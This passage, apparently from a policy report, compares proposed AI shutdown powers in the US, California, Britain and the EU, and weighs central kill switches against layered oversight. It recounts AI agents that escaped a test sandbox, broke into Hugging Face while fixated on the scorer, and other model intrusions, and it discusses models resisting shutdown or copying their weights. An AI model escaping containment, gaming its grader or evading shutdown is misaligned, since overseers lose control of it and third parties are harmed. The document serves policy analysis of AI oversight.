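A legal order is enough when the company is willing and able to obey it. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that even if the AI Kill Switch Act succeeds, it will still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The argument for a publicly controlled switch therefore concerns emergencies in which a company refuses, hesitates too long or has lost control of its own machines.

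The last of these is plausible, because in July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If they had used that access to lock out the engineers, an authority with separate control over the chips or the power supply might have been able to act when OpenAI could not. ControlAI comes closest to asking for such control when it says that governments should have kill switches too.

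However, a supporter of a central kill switch or control centre has much more to prove. They must show that the mechanism would work, that the people in charge of it would know when to use it, and that nobody else could gain control of it. They must also explain why one holder would do better than several. For example, a data-centre operator can already cut off a developer that has lost control of its systems, and a government could order it to do so.

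### What a control centre would do

Barnett and colleagues list the measures that authorities would need in order to halt dangerous AI work. The list suggests what the staff of a control centre would do, though the paper does not design a single centre. They also give each measure a preliminary grade for readiness. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

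| Duty | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Find the chips | Use chips that can verify their own location remotely | Low |
| Make inspection easier | Gather AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Inspect data centres | Check the chips on regular visits, or keep inspectors or cameras on site | High |
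| Control how people use the chips | Install controls at the data centre, including kill switches for chips | High |
| Control how people use the chips | Build controls into the chips, or rely on monitoring software | Low |
| Receive reports | Require developers to disclose what their models can do, and protect whistleblowers | High |
| Test models | Use government or independent evaluators | High |

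On an ordinary day, the staff would compare shipping records with inspectors' counts, follow up on missing chips, and read reports from developers. Much of this resembles customs work or nuclear inspection. The low grades matter because without controls in the chips or dependable software, the centre would need inspectors and cooperative data-centre staff to see what was happening and to stop it.

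The centre would also run drills. ControlAI suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing companies that fail to comply. A drill would show whether the switches worked and who was on duty to use them, but not how to stop a system that was trying to stay on. It would also reveal which hospitals or banks could not manage for five minutes without AI, though the disruption might make the first drill expensive. ControlAI also wants a line between world leaders modelled on the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour.

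In an emergency the centre would have to trace the system, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down. Barnett and colleagues suggest finding the machines it runs on, for example from their internet addresses. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms would check their customers' identities, to make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while the system remains in data centres, but possibly infeasible once it has spread to personal computers. In Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide on shutdown orders after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce. A control centre could provide the information for that decision.

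Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI. Barnett and Scher also give their own off switch a medium rating for the risk of locking in a bad regime, though its other three ratings are low.

### Public opinion

Lieu's office says that 86% of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters from online opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The survey ran on 10 and 11 June, just before the Commerce Department's order and a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In the full questionnaire, published as the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents said whether they agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful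 AI systems." Only 6% disagreed, and 9% were not sure. Support was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35.

The question didn't specify who would hold the switch, how it would work or what it would cost. The answers show that people want a way to stop powerful AI systems, but Lieu overstates the result when he cites it as support for a legal requirement on companies. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions an objection. When the institute told people elsewhere in the survey that critics feared too much government influence or control, 59% supported government safety testing and 65% supported a formal safety review. These are different policies, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The institute also has a stake in the subject. TIME described it in 2024 as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach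 to AI.

*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey by the polling company Verasight, reports that 80% of 1,690 American adults thought the federal government should be able to stop a company from releasing a risky AI system. Verasight questioned them on 18 and 19 June, and the margin of error was 2.8 points. Support for shutdown orders may be lower, because shutting down a model that people already depend on is more disruptive than blocking a release. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. The survey also found that 43% thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

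*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll, reported by Politico after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Neither question was about whether one body should operate a switch for every developer.

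## What the proposed shutdown laws would allow

The polls found broad support for an off switch, but in December 2026 no American statute specifically gave officials the power to shut down AI. A bill in Congress would do so, as would a law based on recommendations that California published in November. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed a similar power over data centres. EU law already provides a way to withdraw a model from the market, but it is not an emergency procedure. In every case, a government would instruct a company to stop something, and the company's own staff would have to do it.

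### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the draft on his website, is dated 13 July, ten days before he and Moran introduced the bill. The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects networks and essential services.

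The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These thresholds would leave out a new company in its first year of sales, however capable its model, and a developer that gave its weights away and earned little from them. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, taking into account how developers release their weights, so some of these gaps might close without another act of Congress.

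The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Developers that run their own models can already do most of this. The draft provides for a weaker graduated response than Lieu describes. The Secretary would have to consider requiring intermediate measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, but could decide against them. An emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

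The listed actions do not include halting training, though a model can cause trouble before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's internal model did in July. An order "may include" the listed actions, so the Secretary could argue that it may also include others, such as halting a training run. The company would reply that Congress named only actions on a running model and never required companies to have a way of stopping training. However, in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts at each task, which is inference, so an order to stop all inference would interrupt that kind of training even if the drafters did not intend it to.

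The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
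- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

That definition of loss of control is much broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Lieu's examples include a system that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the general wording could also cover a coding agent that rewrites a customer's tests so that faulty code passes. It might even cover an employee blocking a shutdown order, because it doesn't require the AI system itself to commit the sabotage.

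The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had happened, so a credible warning that a model was about to do something terrible would not be enough. The incident need not have hurt anyone, however, and the bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary would have to consult two officials, but they could not block the order. An order could therefore come too late or with very little justification, depending on how cautious the Secretary is.

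After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and the records of how the system ran, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this by audit, inspection or other means, and would report to Congress. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not rule out an automatic pause during a court challenge, and the court could presumably suspend an order under its ordinary powers. Orders would not expire, so a company that had repaired the fault would still need the Secretary or a court to let it restart the system.

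Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A $20 million penalty is nearly fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the revenue threshold, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that takes in $50 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay for a week while it fought the order. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order the company to comply.

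### The July attack under Lieu's definitions

If the bill had been law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have counted as a covered company because of the models it sells. But most of the agents were copies of an unreleased internal model, and the bill describes a covered company as one that offers "such technology" to third parties and earns its revenue from it. If a court applied that test to each model separately, the law would not cover the internal model. If one successful product were enough to bring in all of a company's expensive systems, the law would cover it, provided its development had used enough compute. GPT-5.6 Sol would be more clearly covered because OpenAI offered it to the public.

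The agents' conduct fits the loss-of-control definition fairly well, because they got around security restrictions to break into another company, which OpenAI had not intended. The clause on deaths and economic damage would have been much harder to apply, since nobody died and OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

The larger obstacle is that a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its flaws.) OpenAI was running a structured test. The government could argue that the test covered only the sandbox, not Hugging Face's servers. Lieu's definition of red-teaming supports that argument, because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking the test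 when they broke in. The agents' written reasoning would be good evidence for this, because so much of it was about the scorer.

To issue any order, the Secretary would therefore have had to take a disputed view of the testing exclusion. An order covering the internal model would have required a second disputed view, and a court might well have rejected both. An order limited to Sol would have left most of the attackers running, and if it had stopped all inference by Sol, it would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test. The Secretary might also have learned of the incident too late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had begun on 19 July, when OpenAI started shutting down the test runs, a report on the last permitted day would have arrived on 3 August.

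The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But the intrusions by Anthropic's models, those in the British institute's hacking challenge and those in India also happened during research or testing. As drafted, the bill could exempt many of the most serious incidents of 2026 from shutdown orders. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

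The bill had not become law by December. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it to try again. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports strong AI regulation, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that such rules would need enough votes in Congress to override a presidential veto, and that they don't yet have that support.

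### California's vetoed bill

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. This older bill went further than Lieu's on training. It would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, and the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted reports. It did not give any official an emergency power to order a shutdown.

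Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and crush the open-source AI community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control partly addressed this concern, since developers would not have had to switch off models on other people's computers. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a later California State Assembly analysis, he accepted the need for safety protocols but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then set up a working group of experts to provide that analysis.

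The group's report led to SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut anything down. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control is reportable if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls can also trigger a report. An intrusion like the one in July, which injured nobody, could easily meet neither definition.

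### What Newsom asked for in 2026

Newsom changed course after the summer's incidents. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble mentions AI agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), presented the order as a step towards an AI kill switch, but the order did not require one. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, it directed two state agencies to assess whether requiring a kill switch by law, with independent experts continually checking that it worked, would be feasible and effective. Their recommendations were due by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that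 some of the measures under study had been in the bill he vetoed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent proposals in October, but they disagreed about who should decide to stop a model. Anthropic wanted courts to decide, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Under its plan, once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, the Attorney General could ask a judge to suspend a model's deployment, its use inside the company or its further development. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose, according to a Russian account, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

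OpenAI objected to the word "switch" because no single button works for every AI system. Depending on the emergency, people might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, take away its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted the law to divide responsibility for these steps among developers, cloud companies and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls. It also warned that a developer can't always disable independent copies of an open-weight model. Anthropic used the term "circuit breaker" for similar measures, which could isolate one agent, one customer, one deployment or the whole model.

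Going to court first protects a company from an arbitrary order, but it takes time, and a judge would need evidence that might not exist in the first hours of an emergency. OpenAI's approach is faster if the developer is alert and willing to act. It does little to stop a developer that has misjudged the danger or would rather keep selling the product.

### The California report

The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's main proposals as mandatory standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdown authority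 and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

The report gives developers the first responsibility for shutdown. Each company would prepare a plan with its cloud suppliers for containing its models, and would have to act as soon as it discovered a serious fault. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account, lists halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access among the plan's measures. Shutting everything down would be a last resort. The state could step in if a grave danger arose, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company couldn't or wouldn't act. The state's order would bind the company immediately and remain in force during any court challenge.

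Under California's proposal, an official would decide first and a judge would review the decision afterwards, which differs from what both companies suggested. The proposal also differs from Lieu's bill in two useful ways. California could act on an imminent danger without waiting for an incident, and the measures a developer had to prepare would include stopping a training run. But the state would have to show that the developer was failing to deal with the problem, which Lieu's bill would not require of the Secretary.

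Accounts of that last condition vary. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a power to be used when companies refuse to act, whereas Al Bayan's account also covers companies that are unable to. The difference matters when a developer has lost control of its own machines, because an order addressed only to that developer would achieve nothing, but one that also reached its cloud suppliers might work. Legislators will have to decide who can receive a shutdown order, as well as who can issue it.

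The report would also require independent bodies to test the shutdown plans regularly. According to Wiblin, the tests would look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting, a model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the controls. This is a better requirement than simply having a switch, because a company could truthfully certify a switch that had only been shown to work under normal conditions. An order to a developer would not solve the problem of models already running on independent outside servers, which the report concedes would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan.

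The July attack is also a hard case for the California plan, but for different reasons. A cyberattack was in progress, and from 11 to 19 July OpenAI was not acting to contain its agents because it had not understood what was happening. If officials had known, they could have argued that the power was meant for this kind of failure. But California law currently defines a catastrophic risk as one event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of theft or damage. The harm from the attack was far below those thresholds, although an official watching it on 11 July could not have known where it would stop. Officials' power to order a shutdown would have depended on how far the law let them act on what the agents might do next, and on whether legislators copied Lieu's exclusion for testing.

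The proposed reporting rules would help only after a company had noticed an incident. Most deadlines would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody. In July, Hugging Face would have been better placed than OpenAI to raise the alarm, because it could see the attack on its own servers.

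These proposals are still only recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills when they returned on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His statement did not mention the proposed power to limit the share of a company's compute used by AI systems doing AI research, which Wiblin considers the most valuable part of the plan. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Cuéllar helped lead the working group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto.

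By default, a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses, which the Democrats have if nearly all of them agree. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If companies sue, Wiblin expects them to claim that California has violated free speech, regulated activity outside its borders or, in the case of the shutdown power, denied them due process. The due process claim is probably the most serious, because under the plan a company would lose its product before any judge had heard its case.

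### Britain's proposal for data centres

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" in an AI security or operational emergency. With these powers, the minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it. ControlAI published the clause as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

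A power over data centres avoids several of the gaps in the American bill. It applies whether the model is in training, in testing or on sale, and whether or not the developer earns $500 million from it. The minister could even shut down a copy of an open-weight model that its developer had lost track of, if it was running in a British data centre. But the minister would have no authority over a data centre in Virginia, even if the model there served British users. Closing an entire site could also take down hospital records or payment systems hosted there, so a sensible minister would try the narrower power over AI systems first.

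Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a 16 June Commons debate on new clauses. By July the bill was in the House of Lords, where peers were preparing to examine it in Grand Committee (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*). Sobel's clause was not a government amendment, and amendments from outside the government seldom become law without ministers' support. Even if Parliament adopted the clause, a minister would need to make regulations before anyone could use the power.

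### The European Union's two mechanisms

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include certain tools for hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. The "safe state" requirement is useful because stopping a machine in the middle of an operation may do more harm than letting it finish.

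But the stop button is for whoever is using the system, and the requirement gives no government the power to press it. The requirement applies to particular uses of AI, so a general-purpose model doesn't need a stop button merely because it is powerful. A change to the law in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

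Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk from the most capable models that could spread harm across the EU. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to such a risk. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer binding commitments instead.

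Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the highest penalty in Lieu's bill. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, but under the EU treaties the measure stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

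However, the procedure is not designed for speed. Evaluation and dialogue suit a model with a persistent fault, but would be little use against agents that are already breaking into servers. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would have been hard to use against the internal model behind most of the July attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

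### The voluntary accord

The Trump administration prefers to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

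An external auditor could still help, for example by finding that a company was not monitoring its tests. But the accord offers no remedy if a company refuses to stop. Newsom compares federal policy to letting the fox guard the henhouse. The federal government has other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

The table sets out who could stop what under each measure, and where each stood in December 2026.

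| Measure and status | Who orders | What they can stop | Evidence needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act: introduced in July 2026, not law | Secretary of Homeland Security | Inference, user access, particular accounts or the whole system; the list omits training | A covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | To the Secretary within 48 hours, without pausing the order; to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
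| California report: recommendations, not law | The state, if the developer fails to act | Training, agents, access or, as a last resort, the whole model | An imminent and grave danger | To a court, while the order stays in force |
| UK amendment: proposed in the Commons; the bill was in the Lords by July 2026 | Secretary of State, after making regulations | Data centres or AI systems in them | An AI security or operational emergency | Ordinary judicial review, unless regulations add another route |
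| EU AI Act, Article 93: in force, with fines available since August 2026 | European Commission | Availability of a general-purpose model in the EU | Necessity; for risk-reduction measures, serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | To the EU's courts, without automatic suspension |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | That person's judgement | None needed |
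| White House accord: signed in September 2026, voluntary | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the company chooses to stop | The company's own judgement | None |

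## The case against central control and for spreading safeguards out

None of these measures would let an official operate a switch personally, but shutdown laws still have many opponents, who disagree with one another about AI. Some work in security and think a compulsory switch would give attackers something new to exploit. Others distrust the government that would order the shutdowns. Still others fear loss of control as much as Lieu does but think a switch would make everyone else complacent about it.

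### A new weakness in systems people depend on

The Washington Examiner published *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) on 29 July, six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, also posted it. Its authors, who call themselves lawyers and technologists, imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, is trying to take out the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. They argue that a compulsory kill switch would not fix this problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure the economy depends on. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

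The scenario is an odd choice. Locked-out operators could not use a switch that ran on the same servers, but they would want someone outside who could disconnect those servers.

An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would weaken availability, which in security means that a system works when people need it. The act would require developers to keep a way to force their models offline at any time, which the article calls "building a point of failure into technologies we depend on". The article makes the same objection to the Chip Security Act, a separate bill that it describes as a kill switch for the chips themselves.

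The danger of central control is clearest in proposals to build kill switches into AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal by academic and industry researchers to fit the chips with an extra processor that holds a digital licence. A regulator could revoke the licence remotely, and according to Slashdot, a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" in 2024. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the think tank thought existing versions of the technology needed better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An attacker who could forge a revocation or block renewals might disable many chips at once.

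This objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, which would leave the switch with each developer. An attacker who gained control of a developer's serving software could already take its models offline. The main new opening for an attacker would be to forge the official order.

The security argument also concerns people who have done nothing wrong but would lose a service they rely on. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight, and that using a switch too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while larger ones can afford to use a range. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that power grids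 and financial systems are so interconnected that an abrupt stop in one place could cause trouble in others.

These are good reasons to begin with narrow measures and to make hospitals and banks keep a fallback. They are less persuasive as reasons to have no switch, because a business that can't survive a day without one model is already at risk from a technical fault at the developer, which could cause the same outage without warning.

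### Power over speech, companies and competitors

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would let the company decide whether to use it. Paul opposed it anyway because he feared that an open-ended mandate would spread to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

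Lieu's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude the maker of a small prescription checker, which partly answers Paul's question. But if the checker ran on a covered model, it would stop whenever the model did.

WUKY's *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Paul also accused the government of using public money to "surveil and censor your protected speech". He was talking about surveillance, but the worry also applies to kill switches. People use AI models to research, translate and draft what they want to say, and Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use. An official would first need a covered incident, but the bill defines that term so broadly that a government that wanted to silence a campaign might find a pretext in the behaviour of the software the campaign used.

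The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, is more concerned about the risk to companies. It argues that the June order against Anthropic created a standing tool that this administration or any later one could use against any inconvenient lab without showing actual harm. The government acted on a third party's claim. If such a claim is enough to take a product off the market, competitors have an obvious reason to make one.

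A government with the power to order a shutdown may not need to use it, because companies will want to stay on good terms with that government. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic of the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, who thought the message to every American company was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". An authority with that power could make the same threat during an unrelated argument over a contract.

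The R Street Institute also expects other countries to respond to the June order by developing their own AI or finding other suppliers, now that they have seen Washington cut off access without giving a reason. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point from Britain, which lost access to both models without warning. If careless use of an American switch drove away enough foreign customers, the switch would gradually control a smaller share of the world's AI.

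Most of these complaints are about discretion, and clear rules would address some of them. The R Street Institute itself asks for durable, predictable rules. Lieu's bill defines incidents, requires reports to Congress and allows an appeal, which is more than Anthropic had in June. But for anyone who doubts that officials will respect limits in an emergency, the only reliable protection is to divide the power among several holders.

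### A last resort that people may trust too much

Some people who take loss of control seriously still dislike the idea of a kill switch. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online post in favour of switches, describes their objection: a carelessly designed switch can create a false sense of security, so it would be better to solve the underlying problem of misalignment.

People need a last-resort switch only after training has produced an aim that nobody wanted, testing has missed it, and access limits and monitoring have failed to contain the system. A system that has got past all of these safeguards is unusual, and whatever helped it past them may also help it past the switch. A switch that works in a hundred drills on ordinary models may therefore work much less often in a real emergency.

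People may also take more risks because they trust the switch. Mark Beall, arguing for Lieu's bill, said that developers who could shut down their agents would work faster. Beall saw this as an advantage, but these critics fear it. Philosophers have compared the situation to a climber who is certain to fall eventually. A safety measure that lets her climb higher first makes the fall worse. The comparison assumes that the fall is certain and that it gets worse with height. If a switch has a reasonable chance of working, its benefit may outweigh the extra risk that people take because of it. Nobody yet knows how large either effect is.

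Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* extends the complaint to all safety research and calls for a stop to AI development until people have properly discussed safety. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, has said that people should build an off switch while others are building superintelligence. MIRI wants the switch so that governments can halt development before a dangerous system exists. The charge of false confidence applies mainly to a switch that people intend to use after such a system exists.

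### Six layers of oversight

The alternative to a central switch is layered oversight, in which different parties hold several independent safeguards so that no single failure is decisive. Interest in it grew in Britain after the government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would have created an AI kill switch. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government replied that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. The executive at the data company ThoughtSpot who wrote the article would prefer organisations to find out which systems each agent can reach, so that they can revoke its access to one without disturbing the rest.

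A full version of the design has six layers.

| Layer | Who holds it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The business that deploys the agent | Use of systems that the task does not require | Harm within the agent's permissions, or with credentials it finds or steals |
| Automatic local stops | The same business, or its security supplier | An agent that behaves abnormally | Harm that looks like normal work, and actions already under way |
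| Tested shutdown duty | Each developer | Every copy of a model that the developer runs | Independent copies, and dangers that the developer overlooks or denies |
| Independent audits | Accredited outside auditors | Nothing directly, but they can find a weak safeguard before an emergency | Faults that arise between audits, or that the developer hides |
| Cloud cut-off | The cloud company | Everything a customer runs on its machines | Work in private data centres, with other cloud companies or on personal devices |
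| Public authority | A minister, agency or court | Continued operation by a company that refuses to act | Anything officials don't know about or have no legal power over |

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* explains that a business can manage its own agents by first listing them and giving each one an identity separate from that of the employee who launched it. The business then attaches permissions to that identity and can revoke them one at a time. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that an agent that reviews invoices, for example, does not need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details.

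To stop the agent automatically, the business can send all of its requests through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks for signs such as a sudden burst of requests or an unusually large download, and software can then block the agent's credentials without waiting for a person. Axios describes a product called Agent Kill Switch that does this blocking. Its maker claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a cautious buyer would want an independent test.

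Gulf News points out that halting an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The same article cites advice published in August by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

A local stop also has to be in the right place. Unleash, a company that sells software for switching features on and off, admits that a simple switch of this kind would not have stopped the July attack, in which the agents broke out through the underlying infrastructure. OpenAI had bought Statsig, a company with similar tools, the year before, but that did not prevent the attack.

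Developers, auditors and cloud companies cover some of what the local controls miss. ITPro quotes Guccione as saying that a compulsory switch would not make AI secure by itself, but would set an emergency baseline for every frontier developer. Auditors could check that the baseline exists in practice and not only in the company's paperwork. California's November recommendations would have independent bodies test developers' shutdown plans. DW reports that six members of Congress from both parties have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Under their proposal, a new Commerce Department official would accredit and oversee the auditors.

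The cloud company matters most when a developer has lost control of its own software, because the cloud company has separate access to the machines. Mondaq expects disconnection at the data centre to work for now, since third-party data centres host nearly all current AI. Disconnecting AI on a device in a home or office would be harder, because a remote switch needs access that the owner may have disabled.

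This design includes several kill switches, and the government can order their use. Unlike a central switch, it should end most emergencies before they reach the government, and it lets no single official, engineer or intruder control every means of stopping an AI system.

### Why the layers have to be independent

A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous failures. Out of 1,000 failures, the first safeguard misses 100. If the second is independent, it misses 10% of those, which leaves 10, and the third lets through only one. Together they miss 0.1% of failures:

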